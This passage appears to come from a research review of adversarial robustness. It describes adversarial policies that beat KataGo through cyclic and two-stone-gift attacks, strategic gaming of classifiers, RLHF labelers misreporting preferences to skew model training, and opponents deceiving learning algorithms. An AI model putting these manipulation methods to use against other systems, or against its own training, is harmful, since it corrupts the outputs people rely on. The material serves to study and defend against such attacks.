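A program is human-robust if it doesn't make mistakes that a person would have avoided. To make this precise, Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better, the program is not human-robust. The definition needs the observer because people can't be expected to foresee where a superhuman program will fail. It also fixes the set of opponents in advance. Otherwise someone could invent an unbeatable opponent that resigns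 as soon as a human takes over, and no program could qualify as human-robust.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \left\{ C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) \;:\; \Pr[\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p \right\}$$

where $C$ is the compute needed to train the attacker, which may use no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, since a cheaper one may exist. There is also a trivial bound at $p = \tfrac12$. Anyone can retrain a copy of $\pi$ at the original cost, and the copy will win half the time. An attacker who can simply copy the parameters pays nothing, so the measure is only interesting when they are secret. Exploitability, by contrast, takes no account of how hard the best response is to find.

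Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is not robust in this sense.

### Three attempts to fix the weakness

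Go should favour defenders, because an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and the cyclic attack is simple enough that a novice can learn to stop it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each one.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the original attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions where a cyclic attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

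Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been through a year of this training. One new attacker, trained with 6% of the compute used to train the network, won 91% of games at 512 visits. Instead of using a ring, it got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it, and an attacker's group that had looked dead survived. A second attacker used a new version of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

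Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the second's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for 293 more GPU-days, after which it beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

The second defence used iterated adversarial training instead of hand-chosen positions. Over nine rounds, it alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker against the improved defender and started the next round.

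After nine rounds, the defender could beat every attacker it had faced, but a new attacker, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It did much worse against deeper search, winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

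The low figures at 4,096 visits are evidence of progress, because the original attacker won 97% of games at that level against the undefended program, but they don't show that the defender is safe there. The ninth-round attacker, which built on all the earlier rounds, won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Attack training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so an attacker that has stalled may just need more training.

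The defence also weakened the network in ordinary play. It lost 66% of games to the undefended network it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might be at fault. This kind of network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

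The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This is good evidence that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability, though a deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust to cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

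The table compares the main attacks. Compute is the attacker's total, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo May 2024 | New cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
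| Nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The first row has 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues had. The percentages also depend on what counts as the defender's training. For the nine-round defender, this includes the original KataGo run and the compute used to train the earlier attackers. The vision transformer's 467% is a poor measure of how much compute it takes to attack, because its own training was short. Retraining the attacker took roughly 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

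None of the defended programs is human-robust, since an amateur could stop these attacks almost every time. They also lack strong inference-compute robustness against the best attackers, although extra search works fairly well against the two-stone gift and the new cyclic attacks.

### Why self-play left the gap

Go has an unexploitable strategy because it is a finite two-player zero-sum game in which both players see everything. Working backwards from the end of the game would find such a strategy, with no need for randomisation, but this is far beyond any computer. Researchers have also proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, but KataGo's training is not one of them.

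Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, where the opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. Suppose the network wrongly judges a surrounded ring of stones to be safe. The side with the ring doesn't defend it, but the other side doesn't attack it either, because both use the same network. The mistake then doesn't lose games, so training does little to correct it. An opponent that doesn't share the mistake can win by attacking the ring.

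This explanation fits the fact that several similarly trained programs share the weakness, but it doesn't explain why the weakness survived nine rounds of training against cyclic attacks. By then the defender had played many games where the safety of a ring decided the result, and it still failed when the attacker changed the shape of the stones inside. These variations make almost no difference to a person. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer also pointed out that the new attack on the nine-round defender and the attack on the vision transformer are both still cyclic. So part of the problem seems to be that the networks don't learn the general idea from examples. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the cause is self-play or deep learning more generally.

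Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO, which trains against a growing population of strategies, or DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium, might find the cyclic attack and remove the weakness automatically, but they tested neither. These methods could help a great deal if KataGo's problem is a lack of varied opponents. But the nine-round defence also found attacks automatically and trained on them, so a method that only finds more attacks may run into the same difficulty.

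It may also take too much compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent training the defender. Tseng and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by how little compute it takes to defend against any fixed attack. If varied attacks could be produced much faster, a defender might be able to train on enough of them to resist those it hasn't seen. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is in use, so that an attacker can't practise against a fixed version.

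### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network in these experiments. Wu began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because this would have required extra engineering. Their results therefore don't show how robust today's KataGo is, though they give little reason to expect that greater strength alone has fixed the problem.

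Ke Jie, a top player who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by playing like a fool. He described the same method Pelrine had used, which is to copy weak programs trained to beat strong ones. He also said he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick, but that is conjecture. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

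Beating KataGo by playing well is much harder than beating it with the cyclic attack. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it 2–1 in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, he played a long standard opening sequence, which left KataGo less open board to catch up in, and he kept enough of his early lead through a fierce middle game to win. Pelrine, who is not a top professional, had used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

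## Data supplied by people who respond to the decision rule

Strategic data manipulation means changing one's own data, reports or behaviour to alter what a learner decides or learns. For example, a loan applicant may change the data that a bank's model sees in order to get the loan. Unlike the attackers trained to make KataGo lose, the applicant doesn't need the model to fail.

Strategic manipulation differs from other sources of misleading data because the people whom the data describe change it themselves, in response to the decision rule. If the bank stops counting credit cards, applicants stop opening cards to impress it. A typing error in an applicant's income is noise, and a recession that lowers many incomes is ordinary distribution shift. Both happen regardless of the bank's rule. In third-party poisoning, an outsider corrupts records about other people. More data averages out random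 noise but not strategic manipulation, and a retrained model may just set off new changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting drift that a model's own predictions cause.

### Strategic classification

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books when it admits students. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game with two steps. The learner first publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people. A person with true features $x$ then chooses which features $z$ to present:

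$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_z \; \big[\, b \cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(z) = \text{accept}\} - c(x, z) \,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the benefit of acceptance and $c(x,z)$ the cost of changing $x$ into $z$. A person changes features only if the cheapest change that leads to acceptance costs less than $b$. The learner wants the decision that is right for the original features, $h(x)$, and so chooses $f$ to maximise

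$$\Pr\big[f(\Delta_f(x)) = h(x)\big]$$

This setting is a Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. It isn't zero-sum, since admitting a good student benefits both the student and the school. Researchers therefore usually measure a rule by its error rate after people have responded, rather than by its exploitability.

Suppose a bank should approve applicants whose true scores are 0.6 or more, and true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by $d$ costs $5d$, so applicants gain by raising their scores by up to 0.2 if that gets them approved. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.6, everyone with a true score above 0.4 gets a loan, and the bank wrongly approves 20% of all applicants. If it sets the threshold at 0.8, only people with true scores above 0.6 gain by reaching it, so the bank approves exactly the qualified applicants (someone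 at exactly 0.6 is indifferent).

The bank's perfect accuracy requires qualified applicants with true scores below 0.8 to pay to raise their scores. Someone with a true score of 0.7 must spend 0.5, and someone just above 0.6 must spend nearly the full value of the loan. The average for those between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.5, while unqualified applicants spend nothing. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which better accuracy for the learner increased this social burden and unfairness. Unequal costs add to the unfairness. An unqualified applicant with a true score of 0.45 who pays 2.5 per unit can gain 0.4 and pass the 0.8 threshold, while a qualified applicant with a true score of 0.65 who pays 10 per unit can gain only 0.1 and fails.

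The higher threshold also relies on qualified people manipulating their scores. If they all report their true scores and only the unqualified manipulate, a threshold of 0.8 rejects everyone whose true score is between 0.6 and 0.8. Lowering it to $t$ lets in unqualified applicants with true scores of $t - 0.2$ or more. The bank then wrongly approves a share $0.8 - t$ of applicants and wrongly rejects a share $t - 0.6$. The two shares add up to 20%, so no threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than any other.

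The cost in this example is separable, meaning it has the form $c(x,z) = \max\{0,\, c_2(z) - c_1(x)\}$. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for separable costs that gets as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy, whereas even approximating the best rule is NP-hard for general costs. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough cost model for how spammers change their messages. Their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost model was significantly wrong.

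### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

Many organisations wait for new data and retrain instead of trying to predict how people will respond. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Strategic classification is a special case of this problem. Another example is a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

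Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Repeated retraining instead fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

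A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data would not improve it. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, point out that stable models correspond to Nash equilibria and optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria.

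One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, shows how the two can differ. A model takes a feature $x$ that is either +1 or −1 and predicts that an event has probability $0.5 + \theta x$. The true probability is $0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2\theta x$, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Retraining sets the next $\theta$ to $0.2 + 0.2\theta$. Starting from $\theta = 0.2$, retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. At $\theta = 0.25$, the model predicts 75% when $x = 1$, and the event happens 75% of the time.

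But under squared loss the performative risk, $0.25 - 0.4\theta + 0.6\theta^2$, is smallest at $\theta = \tfrac13$. The optimal model predicts 83% when $x = 1$, although the event happens only 77% of the time. It is less calibrated than the stable model, but its more extreme predictions make the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Its risk is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Retraining doesn't find the optimal model because each round treats the current data as fixed.

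Retraining can also undo a good rule. When the bank uses a threshold of 0.8, the recorded scores are either below 0.6 or at least 0.8, and every threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 fits them perfectly. A bank that retrains on these records might return to 0.6 and start approving unqualified applicants again.

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. $L$ measures how far the data shift when the parameters change, $\beta$ how strongly a shift in the data or parameters changes the gradient of the loss, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If two models differ by some distance, retraining both of them multiplies that distance by at most

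$$\rho = \frac{L\beta}{\gamma}$$

If $\rho < 1$, retraining converges to a single stable model. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten rounds reduce the distance to it by a factor of about 1,000. If the loss also changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within $2L_zL/\gamma$ of every optimal one, so the choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters less when people respond weakly.

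If $\rho$ is 1 or more, retraining can oscillate forever, as the defender and attacker did in the two-site game. Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a different algorithm could still find a stable model. They proved that finding even an approximately stable one is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, once $\rho$ exceeds 1 by a margin comparable to the required precision. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. Adding a penalty on large parameters can bring $\rho$ below 1, but it may also remove the desirable equilibria.

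Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with credit data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten features. The classifier settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change. Only one of the settings they tried met the condition $\rho < 1$, so the theorem may be quite conservative in practice. The simulated people responded according to a formula, and real borrowers may behave differently.

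Handina and Mazumdar found that a richer model class can leave the learner worse off at a Nash equilibrium. This does not happen when the learner commits first and anticipates how people will respond. A bank that only retrains its model might still end up worse off with a more flexible one.

### When the learner doesn't know the costs

To set the threshold at 0.8, the bank had to know that a rise of $d$ costs $5d$. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops this requirement. In its model, people arrive one at a time. The learner publishes a linear rule $\beta_t$, sees the features $\hat{x}_t$ that the person presents, and then learns the correct label $y_t$. It never sees the person's true features or costs, which can differ from person to person.

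They judge the learner by its Stackelberg regret, which compares its total loss $c$ with that of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} c\big(\hat{x}_t(\beta_t), y_t, \beta_t\big) - \min_{\beta} \sum_{t=1}^{n} c\big(\hat{x}_t(\beta), y_t, \beta\big)$$

The second sum uses $\hat{x}_t(\beta)$ because people would have responded differently to a different rule, so replaying the recorded data under that rule would give the wrong answer.

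Dong and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero if the costs meet certain conditions. One condition is that doubling a change must more than double its cost, as with squared distance. The bank's cost of $5d$ only doubles, so it doesn't meet this condition. People in their model want the highest score they can get, so with a proportional cost they would either not change at all or keep changing without limit.

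They also assume that only people with a negative label, such as spammers, act strategically. Honest people would present the same data under any rule, so the learner can use their data to calculate how to improve the rule. A strategic response shows only how well the current rule did. The regret bound therefore improves as the share of honest people grows.

### Hiding or randomising the rule

Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on keeping the rule secret, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also backfire. If the bank hides its threshold of 0.8, a qualified applicant with a score of 0.65 may guess that it is 0.75, raise their score to that level at a cost of 0.5 and still be rejected. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to estimate a hidden rule from data.

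*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proposes publishing a set of rules with their probabilities, then drawing one at random for each decision after the person has responded. The best mixture can't do worse than the best single rule, because using one rule with certainty is also a mixture. It can do better because a change that satisfies only one of two equally likely rules brings half the benefit on average. In the bank example, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval would raise their score by at most 0.1, instead of 0.2 when approval is certain.

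In one synthetic example, the people to accept form a central cluster and the people to reject form a ring around it. The best single rule of the allowed type misjudges 43% of people, and an even mixture of two such rules misjudges 34%. On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming the rule was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little. A hidden fixed rule sometimes did better than the mixture, but it lost this advantage once people pooled a few observations. The mixture kept its advantage because people could not predict the next draw from past decisions.

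The case where people see the drawn rule is less obvious. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that makes $T$ decisions. Before each draw, an adversary who knows the learner's probabilities picks a person, who then sees the drawn rule and responds. If one of $n$ candidate rules would make no mistakes, a simple deterministic learner can try each rule until it fails, making at most $n - 1$ mistakes.

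The randomised learner usually draws a rule from those it hasn't ruled out, but occasionally it accepts everyone for one round. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the learner sees a person's true features and can check every remaining rule at once. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 decisions, the proof gives an upper bound of about 520 expected mistakes, compared with 999 for the simple learner, which tries the rules one by one. With a million decisions, the bound rises to about 5,200, and the simple learner has the better guarantee.

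Randomising helps over short horizons but not over long ones, at least in the worst case. Hutton and colleagues prove this with a game in which one type of person can fool all of the learner's $n$ candidate rules except the right one. Each mistake rules out only one candidate, so over a long enough run any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $n$. If no rule is perfect, randomising achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T \log n}$ over $T$ rounds, the same rate as in ordinary online learning, but the learner must be allowed to accept everyone occasionally, even if that isn't one of its $n$ rules.

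In this setting, the learner does better by revealing the draw than by hiding it, the opposite of what Geary and Gouk's approach might suggest. In their model, people incur a penalty for changes, so a lower chance of approval can deter them. In the online model, people can make any change within their reach without penalty, so uncertainty about the rule deters them much less.

### Gaming and real improvement

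The models above mostly assume that the changes people make don't affect the correct decision, just as unread books don't make a child a better student. But an applicant who raises a test score by studying may become more qualified.

The choice of threshold in the bank example can reverse if raising a score makes the applicant equally more creditworthy. With a threshold of 0.6, applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 improve until they qualify. The bank makes no mistakes, and the qualified share of applicants rises from 40% to 60%. With a threshold of 0.8, those applicants have no reason to improve, because reaching 0.8 would cost more than the loan is worth. Applicants between 0.6 and 0.8, who are already qualified, spend effort that the bank doesn't need. The 0.8 threshold was best against gaming, but here it is worse than 0.6.

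The bank can't tell from the recorded scores which case it is in. With a threshold of 0.6, someone who started at 0.5 shows up at 0.6 either way. The bank has to find out whether the feature causes the outcome or is only correlated with it, for example by checking whether people who raised their scores repay their loans. Performative prediction allows both cases, because $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ covers outcomes as well as features. However, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes, the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to the model instead of modelling what people want. So even if retraining produces a stable model, the bank still doesn't know whether its applicants have improved.

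### People who misreport their preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people called labelers compare pairs of answers and an algorithm infers what they value. Labelers who disagree about how the model should behave have a reason to misreport. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how misreporting can work when the algorithm picks the answer with the highest average value.

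Suppose answers have two qualities. Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first quality and labeler 2 only about the second. Labeler 1 can pretend to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first:

| Value of each answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
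| Average if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1, misreporting | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average if labeler 1 misreports | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The lie switches the choice from A to B. Labeler 1 gains 0.25, labeler 2 loses 0.5, and the true average falls. Labelers never state these values directly, so the algorithm infers them by assuming that people choose more consistently when they care more. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than an honest labeler would.

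In the worst case, a single labeler can do almost unlimited damage by pretending to care strongly about a quality that matters to nobody. The proof uses a somewhat contrived case in which each of the other $k-1$ labelers has a preference only $1/(k-1)$ as strong as the maximum, so one labeler at full strength can just outweigh them all.

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average value. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. Choosing the shared answer gives an average value of 0.99. But by a classic theorem on voting, a strategyproof method can in general only follow a particular labeler, choose between two answers fixed in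 advance, or pick randomly among such procedures. Following one labeler gives an average value of 0.01. The loss is often much smaller. In the example with A and B, following a randomly chosen labeler gives an average of 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the best answer.

To reduce this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates the weight each labeler gives each quality, along with the uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each quality. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Using medians limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labelers give a quality weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third claims 9 instead, the average jumps from 0.53 to 3.23 but the median stays at 0.5. With $d$ qualities and $n$ comparisons per labeler, the most anyone can gain by misreporting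 shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well.

This guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the model can adjust every quality independently of the others. Real answers often involve trade-offs, such as between detail and brevity. The paper also claims that the method approaches the best average value as labelers and data increase, but this requires the median preference to be close to the average. If 70% of labelers slightly dislike a quality and 30% love it, the median is negative and the average can be positive, however many labelers there are. The proof treats the gap between median and average as vanishing for a broad class of distributions that includes lopsided ones like this, so the claim seems to need an extra condition, such as symmetry.

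*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines fully strategyproof methods for a model that makes many choices between two options. One method is to hold a separate vote on each choice. Exaggerating is useless because only the direction of a vote counts, and voting for the option one likes less can only help that option. But 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 who care a great deal. A second method is to follow a randomly chosen person, which a single model can reproduce on average. The paper assumes that the method receives people's reported preferences directly, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate them from noisy comparisons.

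These results show what strategic labelers could do, but they don't measure how often it happens. Inconsistent labels aren't good evidence of manipulation, because people also answer inconsistently when they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so it could look like a deliberate campaign. A strategyproof method wouldn't fix this, since these labelers may have no true preference to report.

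Developers could also pay people to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback repeatedly, and looks for a way to weight them so that honest workers gain more influence or pay in the long run. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

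## Opponents who mislead a learner through their behaviour

A loan applicant who games a published rule responds to it once. An opponent who meets the same learner many times can give up some payoff early on to teach the learner something false, then exploit how the learner behaves afterwards.

### An attacker who imitates another attacker

In security games such as airport patrols, the defender's best commitment depends on what the attacker wants. A defender who doesn't know this can try different patrol schedules and infer the attacker's preferences from the responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can defeat this learning by responding as a different type of attacker would.

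In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Both sides get 0 if the attack fails. If the guard is at A with probability $c$ and otherwise at B, the attacker's expected gain is $3(1-c)$ from attacking A and $c$ from attacking B. The defender's best commitment makes these equal, which gives $c = \tfrac34$. With ties broken in the defender's favour, the attacker chooses A, so the defender loses 1/4 on average and the attacker gains 3/4.

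Now suppose the attacker responds to every trial schedule as if A, too, were worth only 1. The defender learns to split the guard's time evenly. The attacker then goes to A and gains 3/2, twice as much as before, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. Because the attacker keeps acting on the false preferences, the defender cannot distinguish it from an attacker who really values the targets equally, however much it observes.

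The attacker's lie makes the game look zero-sum, which leads the defender to its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case over all targets. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to this strategy. The defender could have computed it from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing from learning. The model ignores whatever the attacker gives up during the learning phase because it assumes that this phase is short.

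The defender can counter this deception by not fully trusting what it learns. Suppose there are only two possible attackers, one who values targets A and B at 3 and 1, and one who values both at 1. When the attacker's responses match the second type, the defender guards A 50% of the time but B only 49%. An attacker who really values both targets equally will then attack B and gain 0.51. An impostor must also attack B to keep up the pretence, and gains 0.51, which is less than the 3/4 it would get by being honest. The defender's loss against the first attacker therefore falls back to 1/4, while its loss against the second rises by 0.01.

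This fix fails if the attacker has more types to choose from. For instance, it could act as if A were worth 1.1 and gain about 1.43. Gan and colleagues therefore have the defender commit to a plan that specifies what it will do for every type the attacker might appear to be. They score a plan by the share of the defender's payoff against an honest attacker that it preserves, in the worst case over all types (after shifting payoffs so that none is negative). For a finite list of types, they find the best plan in polynomial time, and it gives every attacker a reason to behave honestly. For an infinite or unknown list, they suggest a heuristic. The defender keeps the learned schedule but randomises which of the attacker's equally good targets it nudges the attacker towards, so an impostor can't be sure of getting the target it wants.

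In simulated games, the benefit of planning for manipulation depended on which attacker types were possible. With randomly drawn types, a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little. When the researchers always included the zero-sum type, that defender did much worse, and the best plan sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss. The second setting seems closer to practice, since an attacker who just wants to do damage is an obvious type to plan for.

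### How far deception can go

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis from security games to all finite leader-follower games. If the leader learns only from the follower's responses, the follower can make it settle on any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower picks an outcome and responds to every other leader strategy in whatever way hurts the leader most, so the leader finds nothing better. The follower can't push the leader any lower, because the leader can secure its maximin payoff without learning.

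A careful leader might notice that no real preferences would produce such responses, so Birmpas and colleagues also show how the follower can compute, in polynomial time, a consistent set of fake payoffs that serves it best.

In one version of their example, the leader earns 1 if both players choose their first option and 0 otherwise. The follower's second option always pays it 0.1, while its first option pays it 1 if the leader chooses the second option and 0 if not. Against an honest follower, the leader plays its first option 90% of the time, which is as often as it can while the follower is still willing to choose its own first option. The leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower pretends that its second option is worth 0.99, the leader can play its first option only 1% of the time. The follower then gets 0.99 and the leader 0.01.

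In these models the leader learns before it plays. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) instead studies a leader who learns from its own rewards during play.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always answers with b₁, so the leader learns to play a₁. A manipulative follower answers a₁ with b₂, which lowers its own reward by 0.05 each time but also reduces the leader's reward for a₁ to 0.1. The leader then moves to a₂, where the follower gets 1 instead of 0.1. The follower must know or learn the leader's payoffs to do this. In Yu and Chen's model, a follower who sees only its own rewards does best by responding honestly.

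A learner that plans ahead can still be at a disadvantage against a better-informed opponent. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which both players choose their algorithms strategically, but one knows the game and the other has only partial information. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value, the payoff from committing optimally to a strategy. For some sets of possible games, no equilibrium gives the learner its own Stackelberg value. Either the play reveals too little about the game, or the informed player would act differently because the learner would use what the play revealed. Many earlier, more optimistic results assumed an opponent who does not think ahead.

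### Steering a no-regret learner

Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what its best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. A well-known example is multiplicative weights, which gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its total past payoff.

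This guarantee does not protect the learner against manipulation, because ordinary regret, unlike Stackelberg regret, takes the opponent's moves as given. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that an opponent can exploit this, as *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) recounts. Their result covers mean-based algorithms, which rarely play an action whose total payoff is well below another's. Multiplicative weights is one of them. In some games where such a learner has at least three actions, an opponent who changes its behaviour over time can earn more per round on average than its Stackelberg value.

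A small game shows how. The opponent chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| D | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play D while the learner plays R, but a learner who expects D will play M. If the opponent plays a fixed mixture, it has to play U at least half the time to make R as good as M for the learner, and then its average payoff when the learner plays R is at most 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

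Now let the opponent play U for 500 rounds and D for the next 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest total so far. (Over a long game, multiplicative weights behaves almost the same way.)

1. During the first 500 rounds the learner plays L. At the end, L has a total of 50, R has 0 and M has −500.
2. When the opponent switches to D, L loses 1 per round and falls to 0 after 50 rounds.
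3. The learner moves to R and stays there for the remaining 450 rounds, because M needs all 500 to make up its deficit.

The opponent earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner earns 0 in total. Always playing M or R would also have earned it 0, and always playing L would have earned it −450, so its regret is zero.

### Swap regret

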